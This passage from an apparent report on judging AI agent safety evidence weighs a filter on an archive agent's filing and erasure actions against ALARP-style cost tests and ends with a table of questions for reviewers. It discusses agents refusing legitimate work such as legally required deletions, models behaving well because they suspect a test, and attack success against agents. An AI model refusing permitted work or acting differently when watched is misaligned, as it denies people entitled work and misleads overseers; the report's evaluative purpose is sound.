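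This is a waste for the filing job. The filter saves at most two and a half hours of corrections a day, so it creates about 67 times as much work as it saves. If the clerks filed the 10,000 blocked letters and misfiled one in 1,000, they would also make ten mistakes.

For the erasure job, the same filter requires about 5.6 hours of checking for each record it saves, which may well be worthwhile. But this assumes the agent fails at the highest rate consistent with the test results. If the true rate is a hundred times lower, saving each record takes about 560 hours.

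British safety law has a test for such trade-offs: operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, applied this test to sites with dangerous chemicals. It told operators to ask what more they could do to reduce the risk, and why they had not done it. They had to adopt any reasonable measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggestion that costs of up to ten times the benefit could be justified, with higher ratios for risks closer to the intolerable limit. The archive's filter would fail that test for filing.

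An agent that refuses legitimate work causes the same kind of harm. If training makes it reluctant to delete anything, it may refuse deletions that privacy law requires. A safety guarantee doesn't prevent this, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their framework could certify a layer that blocks every action.

However, strict enforcement does not always reduce useful work. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Agent-C slightly raised the share of tasks completed within the rules. Bensalem and colleagues also cite VeriGuard, which brought the success rate of attacks close to zero without substantially reducing the number of completed tasks. These systems check specific rules, which may reduce useful work less than making a model more cautious about everything.

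### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with how much harm one failure would cause and how many chances it has to happen, because these determine how much other evidence the decision needs. HSE's guidance for chemical sites similarly called for deeper analysis where the risk was higher. Rough answers to most of the questions below may be enough for the filing agent, but each missing answer is a reason to withhold the erasure agent's permission to erase.

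| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How bad is one failure, and can anyone undo it? | A drill in which staff find and repair failures that testers caused on purpose, with the time this took |
| How many failures could still happen? | The upper limit on the rate, multiplied by the expected number of actions |
| Does "zero" mean that nobody saw the action or that the agent cannot take it? | The number of independent trials, or the software rule that blocks the action and a test of that rule |
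| Would the test have recorded a failure? | The judge's miss rate on known failures of the same kind |
| Do the test inputs resemble real ones? | A comparison with records of real use |
| Who can write text that the agent reads? | A list of all sources of input, and the success rate of attacks after one attempt and after many |
| Does the zero hold outside the scenarios used in training? | Results on scenarios that the developers did not use to train the model or to choose between versions |
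| Did the model behave well because it suspected a test? | Failure rates in realistic simulations, and a comparison of runs with and without signs of suspicion |
| How else could the same harm happen? | A count of the harm itself while software blocks the named action |
| Do the safeguards fail together? | The share of one safeguard's misses that the next one catches |
| What legitimate work does the agent refuse? | Refusal and completion rates for the same version and settings that produced the zero |
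| Does the result apply to the agent now in use? | The exact model, instructions and tools in the test, and new results after every change |
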